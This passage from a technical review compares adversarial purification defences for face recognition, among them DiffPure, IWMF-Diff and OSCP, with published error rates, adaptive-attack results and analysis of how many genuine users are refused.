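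| Time $t^*$ | Noise, in steps out of 255 | Pore kept | Lip edge kept | Eyeglass frame kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 25% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 8% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.15 | 66 | 4% | 48% | 98.9% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 0.7% | 14% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 435 | 0.1% | 2% | 68% |

At $t^*=0.1$, purification weakens both an attack on the pore and the pore's identifying signal by 92%. Purification helps only to the extent that attacks use faint features and recognition uses strong ones. The percentages are only illustrative, because real faces aren't normally distributed and a real diffusion model processes many pixels at once.

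Nie and colleagues found the same pattern on faces when they attacked networks that detect eyeglasses or smiles in CelebA-HQ portraits. With $t^*$ at 0.4, the smile network correctly classified 89.8% of purified clean portraits and 55.7% of purified attacked ones. Raising $t^*$ to 0.5 changed these figures to 87.6% and 59.1%. For eyeglasses, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Nie and colleagues did not test whether a purified face could still be matched to the right person, which depends on much subtler features than glasses.

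In one example from the 2024 paper on IWMF-Diff, doubling the noise lowered an impersonator's match score against the victim from 0.56 to 0.51, but lowered a genuine user's score more, from 0.83 to 0.72.

### Why a plausible face can be the wrong one

The diffusion model replaces the details that the noise destroyed with values typical of the faces it was trained on. For the pore at $t^*=0.1$, the purified value varies from run to run almost as much as it varies between strangers. The result looks like ordinary skin but doesn't match this person's. A small scar could vanish, because most training photographs have smooth skin there.

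Nie and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far the purified picture can lie from the unattacked original. One term in the limit depends only on the noise, and for a crop of 112 by 112 pixels at $t^*=0.1$, that term alone allows an average difference of about 62 steps out of 255 at each pixel value, with 95% confidence. That is more than the 50 steps assumed for two strangers' crops in the example on certified networks. The real difference is normally much smaller, but the theorem can't guarantee that the face still belongs to the same person.

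Later work on general images found that purifiers seldom restore the original image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), they mostly weaken an attack by smoothing it, and diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes than JPEG compression or blurring do, even to clean images.

### The iterative window mean filter

Wang and colleagues designed a filter, the iterative window mean filter (IWMF), that needs no neural network. For each colour channel of an image with height $H$ and width $W$, it repeats the following steps $\lambda HW$ times:

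1. Pick a random position in the image.
2. Compute the mean of the 3-by-3 window around it.
3. Replace all nine values in the window with that mean.

Each window's input includes any changes made by earlier windows, so averages spread into neighbouring windows. An ordinary mean filter changes only the centre pixel of each window and always uses the original values.

Suppose an attack raises five of the nine values by 8 steps and lowers the other four by 8. The changes nearly cancel, so after averaging each pixel is only 0.9 steps too high. If the attacker doubles the budget, the same proportion cancels. Averaging does not reduce an attack that raises all nine values equally.

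The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the blur. With $\lambda=0.25$, a crop of 112 by 112 pixels gets 3,136 windows per channel, and each pixel lies in 2.25 of them on average. Windows placed at random would still miss about one pixel in ten, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that every pixel changes at least once when this average exceeds two. The missed pixels may help genuine users, since they keep some of the original detail.

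In one example from the paper, with diffusion after the filter, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the genuine user's score from 0.83 to 0.70 but left the impersonator's at 0.56, so blurring beyond a certain point only hurts the genuine user.

### Why the filter comes before diffusion

IWMF-Diff applies the filter with $\lambda=0.25$, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and then restores the face with Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models (DDRM), a diffusion method for repairing damaged images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this standard deviation is about 38 on a 0-to-255 scale, slightly less than that of the noise DiffPure adds at $t^*=0.1$. DDRM uses a model pretrained on CelebA. At each step, it partly constrains the image to match the noisy, blurred photograph, so it is less free to produce a different face.

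The order matters because the filter averages out much of the attack before the image reaches the diffusion model, which then sharpens what the filter blurred. In the opposite order, the attack would reach the diffusion model at full strength, and the recognition network would receive a blurred face.

The added noise is also essential, because DDRM was trained to remove normally distributed noise and changes almost nothing when there is none. Wang and colleagues compared the stages by equal error rate, counting accepted attacks as false accepts. They used the SGADV attack, which takes up to 1,000 small steps to move one face's embedding towards another's.

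| Processing | Equal error rate under SGADV |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean filter | 33.40% |
| Noise only | 7.60% |
| IWMF only | 6.36% |
| Diffusion only, no added noise | 82.61% |
| IWMF, then diffusion without added noise | 6.34% |
| Noise, then diffusion (DiffPure) | 5.00% |
| IWMF, noise, then diffusion (IWMF-Diff) | 3.22% |

Noise without any diffusion already gets to 7.60%. The diffusion model, which takes nearly all the computing time, brings that down to 5.00%.

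The "DiffPure" in this comparison appears to be IWMF-Diff with the filter switched off, since the paper's attack algorithm treats it that way. This setup isolates the filter's effect well, but Nie and colleagues' own sampling method might have given somewhat different figures.

### Results on LFW

The main tests used InsightFace, an ArcFace network, on LFW, with 500 attacked photographs for 50 people. All the attacks were impersonations. The white-box attacks could change each pixel value by almost 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and targeted the network without its purifier.

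Wang and colleagues report results at two kinds of threshold. At the "ordinary" threshold in the table, the system refuses genuine pairs as often as it accepts ordinary impostors. At the "raised" threshold, it refuses them as often as it accepts SGADV attacks.

| Defence | Threshold | Genuine pairs refused | SGADV accepted | FGSM accepted | PGD accepted | C&W accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
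| None | Ordinary | 0.28% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiffPure | Ordinary | 0.32% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 69% | 6.8% |
| IWMF | Ordinary | 0.74% | 45.8% | 72.2% | 39.4% | 9.6% |
| IWMF-Diff | Ordinary | 0.72% | 18.6% | 50.8% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| DiffPure | Raised | 5.00% | 5.0% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| IWMF | Raised | 6.36% | 6.2% | 16.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| IWMF-Diff | Raised | 3.22% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

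At the ordinary threshold, DiffPure refuses hardly any extra genuine users but stops only about a quarter of SGADV attacks. In the lower half of the table, most of its apparent protection and most of its refusals of genuine users come from the higher threshold. Purification is still necessary, because without it an attacked photograph can score higher against the victim than the victim's own photographs do, and no threshold could then reject the attack while accepting the victim.

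The raised thresholds were 0.712 for DiffPure, 0.661 for IWMF and 0.635 for IWMF-Diff, compared with 0.613 for the unprotected network. These are probably cosines rescaled to run from 0 to 1, since 0.613 would then correspond to a cosine of 0.23, which is normal for ArcFace. IWMF-Diff needs the smallest increase because it moves attacked photographs furthest from the victim. When tuned to refuse 5.00% of genuine pairs, the same share as DiffPure, it accepted 1.0% of SGADV attacks and 11.2% of FGSM attacks.

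Purification also made most attacked photographs match the attacker again. After an SGADV attack, the unprotected network failed to match 98.3% of photographs to the people in them. At the raised thresholds, DiffPure reduced this to 20.1% and IWMF-Diff to 12.1%. This suggests that both would also help against dodging, although the attacks were not designed for dodging.

With FaceNet, refusals at the raised thresholds were 5.06% for DiffPure and 3.80% for IWMF-Diff, compared with 1.20% for the unprotected network at its ordinary threshold. The filter on its own needed $\lambda=0.85$ for FaceNet, more than twice the 0.40 it needed for InsightFace. Wang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best against SGADV, so an operator with a different network or attacker can expect somewhat worse results.

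### Genuine users at a low FAR

The paper does not give a TAR at a fixed, low FAR. It reports that the area under the curve fell by at most 0.0035 with IWMF or IWMF-Diff, but a small drop in that area can accompany a large drop in TAR at strict thresholds.

At the ordinary thresholds, the FAR equals the refusal rate, which allows a rough estimate of the TAR at a FAR of 0.1%. Under the equal-width normal model, refusal rates of 0.28% with no defence, 0.32% with DiffPure and 0.72% with IWMF-Diff correspond to TARs of about 99.3%, 99.1% and 96.4%. The model has usually predicted too many refusals, so the true loss may be smaller. Even so, on clean photographs DiffPure probably causes very few extra refusals of genuine users, and the filter probably causes more.

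Most LFW photographs are also of good quality. In a dim or blurred one, the noise would hide more of the person's face, and the diffusion model would have to fill in more of it.

### Transferred and larger attacks

Diffusion did little against black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues compared the defences at the unprotected network's threshold, which removes the effect of raising it. DI²-FGSM, an attack that varies the image while computing gradients so that the result works on networks other than the one used to compute it, succeeded 95.0% of the time with no defence and 94.8% with DiffPure. It succeeded 43.3% of the time with IWMF and 44.3% with IWMF-Diff. All the protection came from the filter, and the paper doesn't explain why. At this threshold, IWMF-Diff rejected 1.44% of genuine pairs and DiffPure 0.38%.

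The filter also helped against larger changes, as would be expected, since it cancels opposite changes. Wang and colleagues doubled the maximum change allowed to APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At the raised thresholds, APGD's success rate rose from 17.4% to 92.8% against DiffPure and from 6.6% to 37.2% against IWMF-Diff.

Nor is DiffPure a general answer to visible edits, as the StyleAT tests showed.

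### Running time

Purifying one face took 3.41 seconds with DiffPure, 3.79 seconds with IWMF-Diff and 0.36 seconds with the filter alone. In batches of 500, diffusion took about 0.9 seconds per face, but a phone or a border gate handles one person at a time. Wang and colleagues recommend the filter without diffusion for real-time use, even though it rejects about twice as many genuine pairs at the raised threshold.

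The original DiffPure was even slower. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, Nie and colleagues took 10.56 seconds to process one small CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification. They considered the method unsuitable for real-time tasks.

### Why a purifier can look stronger than it is

To attack a purified system properly, the attacker needs the gradient through both the purifier and the recognition network. The purifier's randomness makes that gradient unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random variation in one pixel's gradient is five times as large as the gradient. A single run then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time, and an attack built from such signs makes slow progress. Averaging over 20 runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), raises this to 81%. A test without EOT may record an attack as failed when it only needed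 more runs.

Random purifiers also let an attacker retry the same photograph and possibly get a different result. If an attacked photograph gets through one purification in twenty, it has a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent tries. A test that purifies each photograph once would show a success rate of 5%. The system can limit the number of tries, but this would also leave genuine users who were refused by chance with fewer retries.

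Long computation causes a separate problem. The usual method of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every step, and a hundred passes through a large network can exceed the available memory. Testers have therefore used substitutes:

- BPDA, already used against image filters, usually treats the purifier as if it did nothing.
- The adjoint method reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the diffusion process. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can build up.
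- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, the shortcut that faster purifiers also use, and computes the gradient through those.

All three approximations can point the attack in a poor direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that BPDA works well on blurring and JPEG, which barely change an image, but much less well on diffusion purifiers, which change it more. *NADD* (2026), a paper on a newer diffusion purifier, calls the surrogate the most precise of the approximations.

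### Re-tests on pictures of objects

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure carefully by the standards of 2022, using the adjoint method with EOT. They reported that it kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with a budget of 8/255. They also found a gradient-free attack less effective, and took this as evidence that DiffPure wasn't merely hiding its gradients.

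A year later, Lee and Kim showed how much DiffPure's accuracy depended on the attack. It was 81.45% under BPDA, 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients, and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The last figure is below the 59% to 65% that the adversarially trained networks of the same architecture reached under AutoAttack in Nie and colleagues' comparison. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

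*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a second re-test that put the robustness of diffusion purification at 45.83%, and another that put it at 16.8% when the tester controlled the random numbers. A real attacker wouldn't know those numbers in advance, so 16.8% is too pessimistic for a system that draws fresh noise each time. But the drop suggests that much of the remaining protection comes from unpredictability, and less from removing the attack. Nie and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

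The computation required has limited how many such tests people run. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, which made it possible to compute the gradient through the whole defence. Attacking 64 images took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 14.1%. The purifier's randomness also sometimes caused errors on images that the network otherwise classified correctly, which makes it harder to tell a successful attack from a random error. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients practical by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all, so approximate gradients are now harder to justify.

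### Adaptive attacks on faces

For face recognition, the main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' own tests. On InsightFace, at the raised thresholds, they ran two attacks meant to get past the purifiers: APGD with EOT, and a version of SGADV that purifies the image at every step before computing the gradient.

| Defence | APGD | APGD with EOT | Adaptive SGADV | Adaptive SGADV, purifier's randomness off |
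|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.4% | 17.6% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| IWMF | 9.2% | 7.6% | 80.4% | 98.8% |
| IWMF-Diff | 6.6% | 5.0% | 77.4% | 92.0% |

APGD with EOT did no better than plain APGD, and did slightly worse against IWMF and IWMF-Diff. Wang and colleagues read the low EOT figures as a sign that the random steps work, but when adapting an attack to a defence brings no gain, the adaptation has probably failed. The adaptive SGADV column confirms that far better attacks existed.

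Even adaptive SGADV is fairly weak. It computes the gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the unpurified one, which is the simplest form of BPDA, and it uses only one random run per step. Lee and Kim's results on objects suggest that better gradients would do more damage, so 77.4% is best read as a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve against IWMF-Diff. Random windows lowered the success rate against IWMF from 98.8% to 80.4%, but some of that benefit might disappear if the attacker averaged over many runs.

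Results on FaceNet were similar, with adaptive SGADV succeeding in 93.6% of cases against DiffPure and 77.8% against IWMF-Diff. IWMF-Diff resists adaptive attacks better than DiffPure, but a system that lets in three out of four informed attackers is not secure. The paper nevertheless concludes that IWMF-Diff meets all four of its requirements for an ideal defence, including resistance to adaptive attacks. A doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification Protecting Face Authentication Systems from Multi-task Gray-box Attacks* (Wang, 2024), has the narrower aim of defending against gray-box attacks, and IWMF-Diff did perform well in that setting.

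## Faster purifiers and purifiers for attacks of unknown strength

DiffPure took more than three seconds to clean one face in Wang and colleagues' tests. It also adds the same amount of noise to every photograph, however strong the attack. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) addresses the speed problem with One Step Control Purification (OSCP), which cleans a large portrait in about half a second. OSCP stopped 86.8% of impersonation attacks on ArcFace, but a purifier that made every face unrecognisable would have scored even higher, and the paper doesn't report whether cleaned faces still match their owners. *Toward Robust Adversarial Purification for Face Recognition Under Intensity-Unknown Attacks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the fixed noise level by adjusting the cleaning to an estimate of the attack's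 strength.

### From a hundred steps to one

DiffPure runs its network once for every denoising step, whereas a consistency model learns to take all the steps at once. Let $z_t$ be a picture at noise level $t$, on a path that runs from the clean picture to pure noise. The model $f$ has to give the same answer from every point on the path:

$$f(z_t,t)=f(z_{t'},t').$$

At the noise-free end of the path, $f$ returns the picture unchanged, so a single pass from any other point should also return the clean picture. Developers usually train $f$ by distillation. An existing diffusion model moves a noisy picture a short way back along the path, and the loss penalizes any difference between $f$'s outputs before and after the move. According to *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024), such a model can also take several steps, which improves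 the pictures but needs more computation.

OSCP distils Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image (the latent) with about a forty-eighth as many numbers as the original. OSCP encodes the upload, adds noise, runs the network once and decodes the result. Lei and colleagues add noise up to step 200 of 1,000. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the latent then keeps about 87% of its strength, and the noise is a little over half as strong as the weakened latent.

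Ordinary distillation teaches a model to remove random noise only. Lei and colleagues mix an attack $\delta$ into the training noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t^*=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\varepsilon+\delta).$$

Here $z$ is the clean latent, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the $\alpha$ of DiffPure's formula. The formula above adds the attack to the noise rather than to the picture, where a real attacker would put it, because a consistency model must return its input unchanged when there is no noise. If the attack were in the picture, the model would have to return the attacked picture at zero noise and the clean one at every other noise level. Because the attack instead fades out along with the noise, the model can return the clean picture at every level.

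The training used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and attacks on an object classifier. It involved no face recognition network.

### Holding the structure in place

When a model rebuilds a picture from heavy noise in one step, the result can differ from the original, so OSCP guides the model with an edge map. The Canny edge detector, which has no learned weights, draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply in the upload. ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, then steers the output to follow those lines. An attack that changes each pixel value by only a few levels should rarely create or erase a strong edge, so the map is mostly reliable even if the upload has been attacked. On 500 ImageNet pictures, edge control raised accuracy on clean images from 75.0% to 77.0%.

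On a face, the edge map traces the jaw, eyelids, nostrils and lips but leaves out eye colour, skin texture and the soft shading that shows the shape of a cheek. The model has to take these from the noisy latent or fill in something typical. Two sisters photographed in the same pose could have very similar edge maps, so edge control probably preserves pose and layout better than it preserves identity.

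### The face test

Lei and colleagues took 1,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ and attacked each with ten steps of PGD to make it match a chosen victim, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The table gives what they call robust accuracy, the share of attacked portraits that did not match the victim.

| Defence | ArcFace | FaceNet | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 2.8% | 51.4% | 2.8% |
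| JPEG compression | 17.3% | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| OSCP without attacks in training | 83.4% | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| OSCP | 86.8% | 97.8% | 84.9% |

One-step diffusion with edge control provides most of the protection. Training on attacks stopped another 34 of the 1,000 impersonations against ArcFace and made no difference for FaceNet. The table doesn't include DiffPure, so it doesn't show whether using one step instead of many reduces protection on faces.

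On one graphics card, OSCP took about 0.1 seconds to purify an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 0.5 seconds for one of 1,024 by 1,024. For the larger size, DiffPure needed about 145 seconds with 100 steps and six minutes with 250. A half-second delay could be acceptable at a border gate. A phone would run OSCP more slowly than the card in the test, and it would have to store a model with around a billion parameters.

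Speed also helps the attacker, because with only one denoising step, an exact gradient no longer takes too much memory to compute. Lei and colleagues ran an attack designed for diffusion purifiers on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255. A ResNet-50 classifier kept 59.0% accuracy with OSCP and 53.8% with DiffPure. The attack had only ten steps. They did not average it over random runs because their model is deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise before the model runs, and the experiments fixed the random seed. They describe no attack on faces that takes the purifier into account.

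### What the 86.8% counts

Write $P$ for the purifier, $F$ for the face network's embedding, $x'$ for the attacked portrait and $x^v$ for the victim's photograph. The defence succeeds in this test when

$$\cos\big(F(P(x')),F(x^v)\big)<\tau .$$

The condition does not refer to the person in the portrait. A purifier that discarded the upload and returned a random stranger's face would therefore have a robust accuracy of about 99% at a threshold with a FAR of 1%, because only about 1% of those strangers would match the victim. That is 12 points higher than OSCP on ArcFace, but the system would refuse about 99% of genuine users.

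The FAR of 1% is an assumption, because Lei and colleagues do not state their threshold. They took some of their code and weights for this test from AMT-GAN, an earlier attack that disguises faces with generated make-up. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), which compares its attack with AMT-GAN, uses a FAR of 1%.

The measure can also slightly understate how well a purifier works, because some attackers already resemble the victim. In *Flux-Guard* (2026), which also tests impersonation on 1,000 CelebA-HQ portraits, between 0.6% and 23.1% of unaltered faces counted as successful impersonations, depending on the test. Some of the 13.2% of portraits that still fooled ArcFace after OSCP may have matched the victim without any attack.

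Quilting, a real defence that rebuilds the picture patch by patch, shows how testing only on attacks can hide a loss of accuracy on clean images. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* simulated a sticker on the foreheads of 1,000 people from LFW and counted how often the system avoided matching them to the victim. Quilting raised that share from 25.6% to 92.2%. On clean LFW pairs, however, it raised the equal error rate from 0.44% to 8.77%. Under the equal-width normal model, a pessimistic guide, that corresponds to a TAR of roughly 35% at a FAR of 0.1%.

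### Checking that the owner still matches

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) sets out what a purifier should do for a classifier $c$:

$$c(P(x'))=c(x)\quad\text{and}\quad c(P(x))=c(x).$$

A cleaned attack should get the same answer as the original picture, and cleaning an unattacked picture should change nothing. OSCP's face test is weaker than the first condition because it accepts any answer except the victim, and it doesn't cover the second.

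For face verification, the second condition becomes the TAR on purified clean photographs, the share of genuine pairs with $\cos(F(P(x)),F(x^r))>\tau$. The stored picture $x^r$ has to be a different photograph of the same person, because a portrait and its own purified copy have the same pose, hair and lighting and would match too easily. As with any defence, the tester also has to reset $\tau$, here on purified impostor pairs. Repeating the measurement with $x'$ in place of $x$ shows how many attacked photographs match the right person after purification.

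Lei and colleagues report neither rate for faces, though the test on clean images would be quick. At a tenth of a second per image, purifying one photograph in each of LFW's 6,000 pairs would take ten minutes.

With OSCP, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.55% to 77.63%. That is a modest loss, but recognizing types of object takes much less detail than telling one face from another. Purification also left images further from the originals than the attack had. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, images differed from the originals by about 5 steps out of 255 per pixel value (root-mean-square). After OSCP they differed by about 16, and DiffPure's result was nearly the same. The purifier's changes may do far less harm than the attacker's because they aren't designed to fool the network, but on a face, some will fall on details that identify the person.

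A cleaned face can also look right and still not match its owner. *AEGIS* (2025) describes a privacy tool that alters 3D facial avatars so that face recognition no longer matches them to their owners. GFPGAN, a network that restores damaged portraits, removed the visible traces of the tool's stronger version, but 0% of the restored faces matched their owners. An impersonation test would have counted all of these faces as successes for the purifier.

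*IVORY*, a face purifier built on Stable Diffusion 3, was designed to recover gender, ethnicity and age group from altered photographs. It was tested on the same three attributes, so a purified face could pass every test and still not match the identity of the person in the original photograph.

### Why one strength does not suit every attack

DiffPure and OSCP both need a noise level chosen in advance. Lei and colleagues varied OSCP's on 500 ImageNet pictures, with an attack budget of 8/255:

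| Noise level (step out of 1,000) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 200 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 250 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Up to step 100, the extra protection does not reduce clean accuracy. After that, clean accuracy falls, and over the last 50 steps it falls by more than accuracy under attack rises.

The best noise setting depends on the strength of the attack. In the simplified calculation for DiffPure, noise at $t^*=0.1$ would shrink an attack of 8 pixel steps on a pore to about 0.6, and an attack of 16 steps to about 1.3. To bring the stronger attack down to 0.6, the operator would have to raise $t^*$ to 0.15, which would cut the surviving share of a lip edge from 68% to 48%. If the operator fixes the setting there to guard against strong attacks, every genuine user loses that detail at every visit.

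Wang and colleagues note that the leading purification methods need to know attack settings such as the size of the perturbation. In practice, the operator has to guess these. If the guess is too low, the defence can fail almost completely, as DiffPure did when the researchers doubled the budget of one attack.

### Estimating the strength first

Xu and colleagues found that purification works better on high-resolution images when the attack is weak, while low-resolution images naturally resist stronger attacks. Their method, Intensity-guided Multi-scale Attention (IMA), combines information from several resolutions and adjusts the combination to the estimated strength of the attack.

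Averaging may explain the pattern. Suppose an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 steps at random. Halving the photograph's width and height averages blocks of four pixels, which reduces the typical error to 4 steps, and halving again reduces it to 2. An attack twice as strong therefore needs one more halving to reach the same error. Each halving also discards three-quarters of the pixels, so keeping the detail is better against a weak attack. The same trade-off applied to the older purifier A-VAE, but its developers had to choose one input size for everybody.

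If the estimate for an unattacked photograph is close to zero, IMA can rely on the sharpest version, so recognition of genuine users should suffer little. The paper's abstract reports that IMA outperformed leading defences against nine dodging and impersonation attacks on LFW and YTF, but it gives no error rates for clean or attacked faces.

The estimate may be a weak point. An attacker who knows the method could look for a strong perturbation that the system rates as weak, much as one would try to evade FaceGuard's detector. Xu and colleagues' tests included white-box attacks, but it is unclear from the abstract whether these were designed to distort the estimate.

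A diffusion purifier can adapt in a similar way. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), a paper on voices, describes sample-specific noise injection. This method replaces the fixed $t^*$ with a noise level for each input, based on the size of the correction that a pretrained diffusion model computes. On faces, this might work badly for a genuine user photographed in unusual lighting or an extreme pose, because the model could compute a large correction and the photograph would then receive the heaviest noise.

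### A filter chosen for each face

The artificial immune system, the defence proposed in the paper with the sticker test, was tested on clean faces. It represents a greyscale face as an average face plus a weighted sum of patterns, called eigenvectors, computed from CelebA. Dropping a pattern removes whatever the attacker added to it, along with that part of the person's appearance. For each upload, a network picks which of the 1,500 most important patterns to keep. By the end of training it kept about 500, so about 500 numbers represented the 12,544 pixels of a 112 by 112 crop.

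PIN, an earlier defence, also filters faces with eigenvectors but does not choose them for each photograph individually. The table gives equal error rates on LFW with ArcFace. The last column is estimated from the equal-width normal model.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Estimated clean TAR at 0.1% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 41.97% | 99.71% | 98% |
| PIN | 1.95% | 6.15% | 29.77% | 85% |
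| Artificial immune system | 1.01% | 4.46% | 14.19% | 94% |

Choosing the filter for each face roughly halved the errors on both clean and PGD-attacked photographs. The two methods may differ in other ways, but this is the best evidence so far that adapting to the photograph helps genuine users. The error rate on clean photographs was still more than twice that of the undefended network.

When the attacker passed each trial image through all 1,500 patterns, the equal error rate under PGD rose from 14.19% to 38.68%. This attack does not account for how the network makes its choice, so a more thorough attack might raise the error rate further. All these attacks had the same strength, about 4% of the size of the image.

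### Later tests

No face purifier from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published TAR on clean photographs at a low FAR. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest alternative, a competition that used 11,000 genuine and 100,000 impostor pairs of good-quality photographs, similar to visa pictures. The attackers had no access to the competing systems.

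The winning system blurred each photograph before passing it to FaceNet, and had an equal error rate of 4.11% on clean pairs. A team that cleaned photographs with a learned restoration network had a rate of 12.90%. Both are poor results for pictures of this quality. But Tremoço and colleagues give no results for the same recognition networks without cleaning, so the errors may come from those networks rather than from the cleaning.

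Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation. One attack, which adds noise in small patches, succeeded in 40.6% of dodging attempts and 19.8% of impersonation attempts against the blurring system, and in 27.6% and 13.9% against the restoration system. A test of impersonation only, like OSCP's, would have produced just the lower figure in each case. A grid of black lines drawn across the face, which requires no knowledge of any network, succeeded in 71% of dodging attempts against the blurring system and 73% against the restoration system.

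## What the measured costs mean for a working system

At a FAR of 0.1%, defended face networks have accepted between 13% and 99.8% of genuine pairs. At the same FAR, a border gate using FaceGuard would refuse about 190 of every 100,000 genuine attempts, and one using PGD-Arc, the ArcFace network from RobFR with PGD training, would refuse about 61,000. Some of this difference comes from the defences and some from how researchers tested them.

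### The published results side by side

The table gives one representative result for each defence. In the last column, "accepted" means genuine pairs that still matched during a dodging attack, and "succeeded" refers to impersonations.

| Defence | Test set | FAR | Clean TAR | What the attacker knew | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ArcFace) | LFW, 484,514 genuine pairs | 0.1% | 99.82% | The network | 34.27% accepted |
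| Adversarial training, FaceGuard's comparison | Same | 0.1% | 96.42% | Undefended network only | 11.23% accepted |
| FaceGuard | Same | 0.1% | 99.81% | Undefended network only | 77.46% accepted |
| PGD-Arc | LFW, 3,000 genuine pairs | 0.1% | 38.88% | Match scores only | 2.27% succeeded |
| Network with guaranteed robustness | Same | 0.1% | 83.97% | Match scores only | 25.53% succeeded |
| MTER, trained on CASIA | LFW | 0.1% | Published only as a graph | Network and defence | 27.4% succeeded |
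| StyleAT (ResNet) | LFW, 216 genuine pairs | 1% | 99.5% | Network and defence | 84.3% accepted |
| DiffPure | LFW | Not reported | 95.00% | Network and defence | 99.4% succeeded |
| IWMF-Diff | LFW | Not reported | 96.78% | Network and defence | 77.4% succeeded |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 200 genuine pairs, all easy for the network | Not reset | 100% | Undefended network only | 59.3% of all pairs judged correctly |
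| OSCP | CelebA-HQ, 1,000 portraits | Not stated | Not reported | Undefended network only | 13.2% succeeded |

No row gives both a clean TAR as a number at a FAR of 0.1% and the result of an attack designed to defeat the defence. MTER comes closest, because its attacks ran on the defended network at that threshold, but its TAR is shown only as a curve. The network by Paik and colleagues instead has a proof of robustness, which holds against every attacker but only for small changes.

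### Refusals per 100,000 attempts

The number of refusals is 100,000 × (100% − TAR). Most systems let a person try again, so the last column shows how many people would be refused on all three tries if the tries were independent.

| Clean TAR | Example | Refusals per 100,000 attempts | People refused three times, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.82% | ArcFace, no defence | 180 | Fewer than 1 |
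| 99.81% | FaceGuard | 190 | Fewer than 1 |
| 96.42% | Adversarial training, FaceGuard's comparison | 3,580 | 5 |
| 83.97% | Guaranteed robustness | 16,030 | 412 |
| 38.88% | PGD-Arc | 61,120 | 22,800 |

Real attempts are not independent, because someone whose stored photograph is ten years old will have the same trouble each time. The number of people locked out should therefore lie between the last two columns. Retries also raise an impostor's chance of being accepted, from one in a thousand to as much as three in a thousand.

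At 96.42%, retries might reduce the problem to a nuisance, with a few thousand people having to look at the camera twice. Retries would not be enough for PGD-Arc, which would still reject more than one person in five under the most favourable assumption.

### Why adversarial training keeps 96% in one test and 39% in another

Both figures are for ArcFace on LFW at a stated FAR of 0.1%. Both networks were trained on CASIA-WebFace, so a difference in training data can't explain the gap, but the tests differed in most other ways.

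| | Adversarial training in FaceGuard's comparison | PGD-Arc and RobFR |
|---|---|---|
| Attack during training | Probably FGSM, one step | PGD, nine steps, budget 8/255 |
| Impostor pairs behind the threshold | About 87 million | 3,000 |
| Attacks in the test | Six dodging attacks made to fool ordinary ArcFace | White-box attacks on the defended network, dodging and impersonation |
| Measure of protection | TAR at 0.1% FAR | Smallest successful change, at the best-accuracy threshold |

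The most likely cause of the gap on clean photographs is the attack used in training. *FaceGuard* lists its adversarial training baseline as a 2017 method that uses FGSM, but does not give the budget for the ArcFace version. In a separate trial by the same researchers, FGSM training lowered FaceNet's accuracy by less than one point, whereas RobFR's nine-step training lowered ArcFace's by about twelve. Attributing the 96.42% to FGSM is an inference, because nobody has trained the same ArcFace network both ways and compared the results.

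The match threshold may also have made the retrained network look better than it was. Deb and colleagues describe "a fixed match threshold" and give ArcFace's as 0.36, but they do not say whether each retrained network got its own threshold. Adversarial training can raise strangers' scores, so a retrained network tested at ordinary ArcFace's threshold could have a FAR well above 0.1%.

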